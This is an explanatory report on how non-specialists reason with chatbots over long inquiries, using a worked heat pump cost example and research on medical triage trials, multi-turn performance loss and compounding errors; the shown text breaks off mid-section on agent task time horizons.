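# How non-specialists reason at length with chatbots and check what they are told

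## What reasoning at length with a chatbot involves

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product built on a language model, a computer program that generates text. People ask chatbots for quick facts and first drafts, but also for help with questions whose answers depend on many connected steps, such as whether to change a heating system, what a set of blood tests means, or whether a contract clause is enforceable. The chatbot replies with pages of explanation, and the user asks follow-up questions and eventually makes a decision. The user is often a non-specialist, someone who lacks the training to judge the answer from their own knowledge.

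The difficulty of judging expertise one lacks is much older than chatbots. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Since automated advice became common, researchers have also studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), chatbots differ from earlier automated advisers in two ways. Their advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more convincing. They also advise on almost any subject in the same voice, so a user who cannot check claims in a given field has little basis for judging the advice.

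### The heat pump question

Suppose a household with a gas boiler asks a chatbot whether to replace it with a heat pump. The figures below are illustrative round numbers in an unnamed currency, not a basis for choosing a heating system.

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outside air into the house, by a process similar to the one that keeps a fridge cold. It adds three or four units of heat to the house for each unit of electricity, as Evans (2026), in *Factcheck*, explains, while a gas boiler always supplies less than one unit of heat per unit of gas. The average of the pump's ratio over a year is its seasonal performance. Electricity costs more per unit than gas, however, so the more efficient machine need not be the cheaper one to run. The chatbot works the question through in kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on an energy bill:

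| Step | Working | Result | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the house needs in a year | estimate for the house | 12,000 kWh | building physics |
| Electricity the pump uses | 12,000 ÷ 3.0 (seasonal performance) | 4,000 kWh | heating engineering |
| Yearly cost of the pump | 4,000 × 0.25 | 1,000 | electricity tariffs |
| Gas the boiler burns | 12,000 ÷ 0.90 (boiler efficiency) | 13,333 kWh | heating engineering |
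| Yearly cost of the boiler | 13,333 × 0.07, plus a standing charge of 100 | about 1,033 | gas tariffs |
| Extra price of installing the pump | price difference after a grant | 1,500 | grant rules, installers' quotes |
| Time to earn back the extra price | 1,500 ÷ 33 saved per year | 45 years | household finance |

On cost alone, the chatbot concludes, the household should keep its boiler.

In this chain of reasoning, later steps use the results of earlier ones. Any of the inputs could be a decisive assumption, meaning that changing it would reverse the conclusion, and the wording does not show which ones are. The fields also affect each other in ways a layperson would be unlikely to guess. The comparison leaves the standing charge, a fixed fee for the gas connection, out of the pump's costs on the assumption that the household will leave the gas network. Evans reports that the British government's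 grant scheme requires owners to remove the boiler completely. A condition of the grant therefore affects the fuel bill, and a family that wants to keep cooking with gas would have to redo the calculation.

Few people know all of these subjects well. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, describe homeowners who lack the technical knowledge for a structured energy assessment and face scattered sources of information. But a heating engineer may also know little about loans, or an accountant about insulation, so whether someone is a non-specialist depends on the step they are working on.

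The answer doesn't show where it might be wrong. Dividing 1,500 by 33 is arithmetic, next winter's demand for heat is an estimate, and the size of the grant depends on current rules, but the chatbot presents all three in the same tone and with the same apparent precision.

This orderliness does not guarantee a good choice. *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (Shu and Zhao, 2025) gave seven models 28 facts about each of 400 real American homes and a priced list of 16 renovation packages, most of which included a heat pump. For each home, the models had to pick the package that would cut carbon dioxide emissions most and the one that would pay for itself soonest. The researchers checked the choices against physical simulations and cost calculations. Most of the models reasoned in structured steps, much as an engineer would, though in simplified form. At best, a model picked the top option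 in 54.5% of cases. Its choice was among the top five in up to 92.8% of cases, but a random pick would be there half the time, because the researchers had merged the packages into ten groups. The models did worse on payback than on emissions, and they often disagreed with one another. They date from September 2024 to February 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about a chatbot of late 2026, but orderly steps can probably still lead to a wrong choice.

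### How a chatbot produces its answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, so that its predictions come to match how people write, and then train it further to favour the kinds of response that graders prefer. A chatbot may also search the web or run a calculation and add the result to the text. But it produces sentences by the same procedure whether or not they rest on a good source, so unsupported sentences sound like supported ones. Wrong outputs are often indistinguishable from correct ones in tone and fluency (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

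Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, holding that such models reproduce patterns of language without understanding what they mean. This is contested, but the household does not need to settle it, because even a model that understood heating could have an out-of-date tariff and would state it as fluently as a current one.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right at the first attempt. With the extra text, it can restate the question, try an approach, check a result and drop a path that fails. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once it has written "4,000 kWh" it can multiply that number by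 the tariff instead of going straight from the question to the payback period. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says the extra text can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Google's *Gemini thinking* advises developers that looking up a fact needs no such reasoning, while hard mathematics and programming need the most. This kind of reasoning is now ordinary, and developers cannot switch it off on Claude Fable 5.2.

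### What the user sees of the reasoning

The user rarely gets to read that text. Anthropic never gives developers the raw reasoning. They can request a summary written by a different model, and most of the recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers an optional summary, and Google returns what it calls thought summaries. Lack and colleagues note that a finished product may reduce the summary to a status label such as "planning" or "evaluating".

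Companies have given several reasons for not showing users a model's full reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the reasoning available for monitoring. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes and criticises this explanation, taking "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on the reasoning. Early in 2025 OpenAI began to show more of the reasoning, but in edited form. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, a processing step simplified the reasoning, removed unsafe material and translated the rest into the user's language. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 displayed all of its reasoning. OpenAI has also released models that anyone can download and run, with the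 raw reasoning open to inspection, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show that reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions meant to stay private. Most users may not miss the raw reasoning. VentureBeat reported that Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, told critics of Google's switch to summaries that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

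Displayed reasoning means the steps, or the summary of them, that a user sees. It includes the explanation in the answer, like the table above, which the model writes for the reader after finishing its hidden work. Displayed reasoning may differ from what produced the answer. For example, the model might have tried a different gas price and discarded it without the household ever knowing. Even the full hidden text may not show how the model reached its answer, since Lack and colleagues cite studies in which the written steps did not reflect that process.

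### Trust, reliance and verification

This report distinguishes trust, reliance and verification, which people confuse in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the chatbot will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is acting on the chatbot's answer, and verification is testing that answer. A homeowner who thinks the chatbot is competent trusts it. One who cancels the installer's visit because of the table relies on the chatbot, and one who checks the price per kWh against a gas bill verifies the answer.

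A person can do any one of these without the others. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some of which were deliberately wrong. The students distrusted AI but used it constantly, and they avoided asking teaching assistants, whom they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent. One said AI was terrible at mathematics but was the only option at two in the morning. Eight students' accounts of their own habits can't establish how common this is, but they show that it happens, and larger bodies of work suggest the same. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on advice without changing how much trust they reported.

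A survey of trust cannot measure how often people act on wrong answers, because that requires knowing which answers were right and observing what people do with them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) looked for experiments that did this with objective measures. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of those studies had novices as participants. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They also warn against reading too much into good results, because someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well without having judged any of it.

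*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that records of real conversations show what users say next, but largely not what they privately believe or later decide. If a homeowner closes the chat and calls an installer to check the chatbot's answer, the record won't show that check.

### How the non-specialist's position differs from the expert's

An expert who reads the heat pump answer can compare each line with what they already know. A novice cannot because, as Goldman explains, much of an expert's argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, which belong to the field and whose truth an outsider cannot assess. Most homeowners can check the price on their own gas bill, but how well two heating systems perform is esoteric to them. The novice also has trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and usually has not heard the counterarguments.

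Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two rival experts: how each argues against the other, whether further experts agree, what credentials and appraisals they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. But his novice listens to a dispute, whereas a chatbot user normally hears from one source, with no rival to challenge it. Goldman already doubted that quick, smooth replies were a sign of expertise, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them. They are even weaker evidence from a chatbot, which replies that way on every subject. A chatbot's stated confidence helps only if the chatbot is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A track record in one field may not transfer to another. Participants interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally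 spot ChatGPT's errors, especially on familiar subjects. On other subjects, one of them judged by whether the phrasing seemed odd.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews studies which found that incorrect AI advice misled novices more easily, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. People who have their own opinion can catch the AI's mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right.

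Palod and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people judge a chatbot's answers. They asked high school graduates whether they could solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, then showed them DeepSeek R1's answers and asked whether each was correct. One group of 25 people saw the answers with no explanation. They judged 80.0% of the answers correctly on problems they said they knew, and 46.7% on problems they said they could not solve. The second figure is about what guessing would give, because the researchers deliberately chose the answers so that half were wrong. Neither percentage is precise, because the group made about 200 judgements spread over three levels of familiarity. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same people could be right just as often by accepting every answer, but nothing in these results suggests that they could pick out the wrong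 answers to problems they could not solve.

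## How people conduct long inquiries and what gets lost on the way

The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used came with all the information needed to solve them. A household that asks about a heat pump has to describe the problem as well as judge the answer, and it usually describes it a piece at a time. It might open with "Should we replace our boiler?", give the size of the house two messages later, and mention the gas cooker only after the chatbot has produced a table of costs. Information can get lost when the user leaves something out, when the chatbot's later answers don't take an earlier detail into account, or when the user misses what matters in pages of text.

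### What the records of conversations show

In the largest collections of chatbot conversations that researchers have published, the typical conversation is a single exchange, meaning one message from the user and one reply. WildChat holds conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration website where visitors could try 25 models. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of one exchange for both, with means of 1.61 for WildChat and 2.02 for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

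Their own collection, ShareChat, contains 142,808 conversations that users of five products made public through share links. These conversations run longer, with a median of two exchanges and a mean of 4.62. A minority of very long conversations raises the mean. Conversations on ChatGPT average 5.28 exchanges, while those on Perplexity, which works more like a search engine, average 1.41. The average reply in ShareChat is about 1,115 tokens long, roughly eight times the length of the average user message.

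For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them use a chatbot for two everyday tasks of their own choosing. The participants also privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The median conversation has 8 messages, or about four exchanges, compared with 2 messages, or about one exchange, in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

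| Collection | Where the conversations come from | Median exchanges | Mean exchanges | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | free chatbot access in return for publication | 1 | 1.6 | people unwilling to publish their chats |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | a demonstration website | 1 | 2.0 | people using an ordinary chatbot product |
| ShareChat | links that users made public | 2 | 4.6 | chats that nobody wanted to show others, probably including many about health or money |
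| ThoughtTrace | paid participants with ten minutes per task | about 4 | about 4 | long inquiries; also has few older people and few without a degree |

None of the four can show how long a serious inquiry lasts. If a homeowner returned to the heat pump question over several weeks and opened a new chat each time, the inquiry would appear as separate short conversations, if at all.

Conversation length differs clearly by subject. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. Tutoring and health had the longest conversations, at 3.13 exchanges on average, followed by relationships and personal reflection at 2.96. Translation averaged 1.35 and making an image 1.08. Conversations therefore tend to run longest when people are trying to understand something or decide what to do.

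Such questions make up a large part of chatbot use. Ma and colleagues compare their results with Signals, OpenAI's published figures on worldwide ChatGPT use. In Signals, requests for information or advice are 42.1% of use, and requests to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code, are 39.8%. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health, accounts for 28.8%, and 62.7% of use is unrelated to work. In the Australian part of WildChat, only 13.9% of conversations are requests for information or advice. Ma and colleagues warn that the two sources cover different people and periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that WildChat contains relatively few inquiries like the household's.

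After their opening message, people mostly build on what came before. Jin and colleagues found that 57.0% of all user messages extended or deepened an earlier request, 12.5% raised something new, and about 5% retried or varied an earlier request. The rest were opening messages. Without those, about three in four messages extended or deepened an earlier request.

### What users leave out

One participant in ThoughtTrace asked for help preparing for a trip. According to their private notes, they were anxious and had little experience of international travel. The chatbot replied with a standard checklist that took no account of the conference they were travelling to attend, and the participant found it generic. In their next message, they didn't mention being disappointed and only asked for a more structured breakdown. Jin and colleagues found that even leading models had difficulty inferring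 such thoughts from the conversation.

Users also spread the details they do give across several messages. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) studied 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public one, using simple keyword rules to identify nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location, a deadline or a correction. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those in PRISM, at least one kind of detail appeared earlier but was missing from the user's last message. Among conversations with five or more user messages, the figure was above 70% in both collections. Nearly a fifth of last messages introduced a kind of detail that had not come up before.

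Tannenbaum also reports that the last message contained a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had written. A random sample of the user's words of the same length would contain almost as many, so the percentage is low because last messages are short.

This doesn't have to cause harm while the chatbot has the whole conversation to work from. But if the household wants a second opinion and copies only its last question, "So which would you choose?", into another chatbot, that chatbot gets almost no information about the problem.

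Users can go back and collect scattered details more easily than they can supply a fact they don't know is important. For example, the household's gas cooker would change the cost comparison, but someone who thinks the question is about heating has no reason to mention it.

### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that measured the information lost in both directions between people and chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do if this happened to them at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors all agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged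 from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could be relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers told the fourth, a control group, to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind their choice, until every group had produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

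| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

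The chatbots did not help. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and 43.0% of all their answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Chatbot users did worse than the control group at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

About a quarter of the correct diagnoses that the models gave when shown the full scenario did not come up in their conversations with participants. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could answer. The researchers point out that doctors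 interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the most serious case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

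More information was lost between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. However, a few participants steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one appears to have withheld a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

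The gap on conditions probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as right if it named at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be right, and participants kept their lists short. But participants also did significantly worse at choosing a course of action than GPT-4o and Command R+ did alone, and list length can't explain that result because each answer was a single option. The scenarios were also scripted. Real patients can notice symptoms that a script leaves out, but they may also be frightened or in pain, and the trial could not show which matters more.

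All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes and may be better at asking for missing facts. But these three named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge alone would not have corrected most of the participants' wrong answers.

Studies of newer models have mostly tested the models without patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, although all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and other models and found that triage failures depend partly on how the test presents the case. Both studies gave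 the models prepared questions, so no patient decided what to type.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited real users by offering the study to 5,960 adults in the United States through Google's health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant built around set steps for preparing to see a doctor. Clinicians rated conversations with the assistant as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health than those with the plain chatbot, and about as safe. The assistant's users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This is a hopeful sign that a chatbot can gather more of the relevant facts when its makers design it to, but the study did not measure whether users reached the right diagnosis.

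When an inquiry runs for days, the user also has to find the right passage again. In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) had ten people who work with data return to an analysis they had done with a chatbot at least a week earlier. A chat transcript mixes the results the user wants to keep with false starts and dead ends, all in the order they happened. The participants had to work out where they had been, recall specific details and decide which results mattered, often using a chart they remembered to find their place. A homeowner looking for the final version of a cost table would face the same problem with less practice.

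### When a task arrives in pieces

A user who gives a chatbot the facts one at a time can get a worse answer than one who gives the same facts all at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting complete instructions into pieces. One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take to have 60? Eight melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, so the answer is five hours.

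In the cut-up version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will get three hours. When the melting comes up, it has to redo the problem with its wrong solution still in the conversation.

The researchers applied this method to about 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including elementary mathematics, programming and summarising documents. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the same models received the complete instruction. On the mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, dropped from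 90.2% to 64.3%. The scoring even favoured the piecemeal conversations, because a model could answer after each message and was credited with its best answer.

When Laban and colleagues put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop in performance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a complex instruction into just two messages was enough to cause a drop.

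Most of the damage was to consistency. The researchers ran every instruction ten times and calculated two measures from the scores, where P90 is the 90th percentile and P10 the 10th:

- aptitude = P90, roughly how well the model does on a good run
- unreliability = P90 − P10, the gap between a good run and a bad one

When the task was split into pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled, to a gap of about 50 points out of 100 between good and bad runs. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did varied greatly from one conversation to the next. A person who has only one conversation cannot tell whether it was a good or bad run.

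Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own earlier attempts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which gave them more chances to make assumptions and later confuse these with what the user had asked for.

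The effect depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no meaningful drop when the researchers gave them a document to translate a couple of sentences at a time, since each new sentence didn't change the earlier ones. The heat pump calculation is more like the snowball problem, because a new fact about the cooker changes the boiler comparison, the saving and the payback period.

Later tests suggest that the problem persists in newer models but is less uniform than the first results implied. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In about a third of comparisons (977 of 2,989), the result was clearly worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. Some of these would be due to chance, since a model can fail on a second attempt at the same question. The size of the drop varied with the task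 and the model, and the models that did best with complete instructions did not necessarily do best with pieces.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separated the effect of rewording a question from the effect of spreading it over several messages. In a test where the model could not look anything up, spreading the question out lowered the score by only 1.5 points out of 100. Training also seems to reduce this loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes teaching small models to hold back their answer until they have the full request. The training used the models' own answers to fully stated instructions as examples, and it closed most of the gap.

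All of these experiments used scripted or simulated users, so their results may not hold for real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants in the Oxford trial with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also found different scenarios hard. Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated user eventually reveals every necessary fact.

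On the other hand, many real conversations are less demanding than a single problem cut into pieces. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, and found that the chatbot could answer 36.4% of follow-up messages without the earlier messages. But it also found cases of the fault that Laban and colleagues describe. In 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies, something from an earlier reply wrongly carried over, and this happened at least once in 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, the model kept its earlier approach even though the user had corrected it or added a detail. The household, for example, might mention the gas cooker and get back a table that still leaves out the standing charge.

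The researchers used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find these cases and confirmed only some of them by hand, so the rate is approximate. For the three most common kinds of faulty reply, they then replaced the chatbot's earlier text with unrelated filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All of these errors disappeared. A few would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, but the result suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors more than the length of the conversation did.

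### Restating the whole problem in a new conversation

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put everything they have said into the first message. This leaves behind the chatbot's old answers, which may be part of the problem. To save effort, the user can ask the chatbot in the old conversation to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and copy the result into the new one.

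Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces of a request as a bulleted list in a single message. Restating the pieces within the old conversation worked less well. In one test, the simulated user ended by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing every piece again. In another, it repeated all the earlier pieces in each new message. Both methods improved the results, but neither matched a single complete message, and repeating the pieces in every message recovered only 15–20% of the loss. Warning the model in advance that the request would arrive in pieces raised scores by about 1%.

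How much a restart helps with current models is less certain. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced all of the chatbot's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and let it write a new final answer. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. They then took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Removing old answers therefore does little for a typical conversation but can improve one that has gone wrong, and users often can't tell which kind they are in.

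Software could do some of this work. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to miscommunication between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They reduced the drop considerably by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the model answers. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text.

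A person who restates a problem by hand should be careful about what goes into the new message. The lists in the experiments were complete and contained only the original instruction. A chatbot's summary might present its own assumptions as things the user said, such as a seasonal performance of 3.0 that nobody has measured. The household should compare the summary with what it knows, delete what the chatbot added, and mark which figures are estimates. The new message would then give the yearly heat demand, the tariffs from the latest bills, the installer's price, the grant on offer and the wish to keep the gas cooker.

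The household will include that last item only if someone has thought of it. Before restating the problem, they could ask the chatbot which facts about the home would change its recommendation. This might bring up the cooker, but the restating experiments did not test this step, because their simulated users already had every fact they needed.

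## How errors pass through a chain of reasoning

Even if the household puts every relevant fact into a single message, the chatbot still has to take several steps to get from those facts to a recommendation, and any step could go wrong.

### Multiplying the chances

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to multiply. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, then:

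probability that every step is right = pⁿ

If a chatbot gets each step right with probability 0.95, it gets all six steps of a six-step answer right with probability 0.74, and all twenty steps of a twenty-step answer with probability 0.36. It would therefore make at least one mistake in most of its twenty-step answers.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps H a model can take before its chance of a flawless chain drops to s:

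H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For an even chance (s = 0.5), H is about 14 steps at 95% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single facts, but it allows a chain ten times as long.

They offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays the same along the whole chain and that the model never repairs a mistake. It also treats errors as independent, whereas a chatbot that misunderstands how tariffs work may get both fuel bills wrong. If errors are not independent, the chance of a flawless chain could lie anywhere between 1 − n(1 − p) and p, which is 0.70 to 0.95 for six steps at 95%. The low end applies if every mistake falls in a different chain, and the high end if the mistakes all fall in the same few chains. The multiplication model gives 0.74, which is close to the low end.

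Errors also tend to recur when a model repeats a whole task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which a model attempted each task several times and either always succeeded or always failed on 83% of them. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Asking a chatbot the same question again may therefore produce the same mistake.

The household also does not need every step to be correct, because some mistakes do not change the recommendation. If the extra price of installing the pump were 1,000 instead of 1,500, the payback period would fall from 45 years to 30, and the chatbot would still advise keeping the boiler.

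### The decisive assumption in the heat pump example

The seasonal performance of 3.0 is different. Here is the same calculation with other values and everything else unchanged:

| Seasonal performance | Electricity used (kWh) | Yearly cost of the pump | Saving per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 4,138 | 1,034 | −1 | never |
| 3.0 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 33 | 45 years |
| 3.4 | 3,529 | 882 | 151 | 9.9 years |
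| 4.0 | 3,000 | 750 | 283 | 5.3 years |

At 4.0, the pump pays for itself in 5.3 years, and many households would buy it. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, and both values are plausible because they lie in the range that Evans gives for heat pumps. Which value is more accurate depends on details of the house, such as the size of its radiators.

The result varies so much because the yearly saving is a small difference between two large bills. Raising the performance from 3.0 to 4.0 cuts the pump's bill by a quarter, or 250, more than seven times the original saving.

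An error in the estimate of how much heat the house needs largely cancels out, because the estimate goes into both bills. At a performance of 3.0, the saving can't exceed 100 a year however little heat the house needs, and the payback period can't fall below 15 years. A layperson can't easily see that the heat estimate matters less than the performance figure, since both are estimates and both appear near the top of the table.

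The multiplication model cannot represent such an error, because it counts each step as either right or wrong. A seasonal performance of 3.0 is a fair estimate for some houses and a poor one for others, so someone could proofread every line of the chatbot's answer without finding anything to correct.

### When the text already contains a mistake

A wrong input spoils the results that depend on it, even if the chatbot makes no further mistakes. In some models, one mistake also makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple task in which they gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per message. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 messages even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more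 than half of its attempts.

The researchers then edited the record of the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth message. They call this self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to add another mistake to a text full of them. Larger models performed better with a long record when it was correct, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate.

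In that experiment, the models answered without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers also tested reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, and their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training rewarded these models for reaching right answers, not for continuing the text. Another is that their reasoning about each new message did not refer back to the earlier answers. Chatbots now commonly reason before answering, so earlier errors probably reduce their accuracy less than they did in older products.

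A reasoning model can still pass on an old mistake. The researchers counted a step as right if the model added the correct number to the total, even when the total was already wrong. A model with a perfect score on this test would therefore carry an early mistake through to the end. Similarly, a chatbot can correctly multiply 4,000 kWh by the tariff when the house would really use 3,000. A long inquiry also makes it useful for a model to look back at its earlier answers. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 sometimes kept its earlier approach after a user had corrected it.

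Accuracy also depends on how much the user asks for at once. Zhao tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. Zhao ran each chain eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short task, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long one.

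When Zhao repeated the experiment with new chains and different settings, the extra errors appeared near the end of the steps that the short and long tasks shared. Among attempts that were right up to step 18, the model made mistakes in the next six steps 1.8% of the time if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% of the time if it continued to step 48. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse in the same way when Zhao extended its task from 48 steps to 96. So there may be no single value of p to put into the formula, even for one model doing one kind of step. These are small models, and larger ones may not have trouble until the chain is much longer.

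### How long a task models can complete

Most reasoning does not divide into equal, countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures the length of a task by the time people need for it, using results from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR gave models tasks in software, cybersecurity and similar fields, and recorded how long people took on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

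Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted the results reasonably well. This means that for every minute of human work a task contains, the model has the same chance of failing. If T is the 50% horizon, then:

chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

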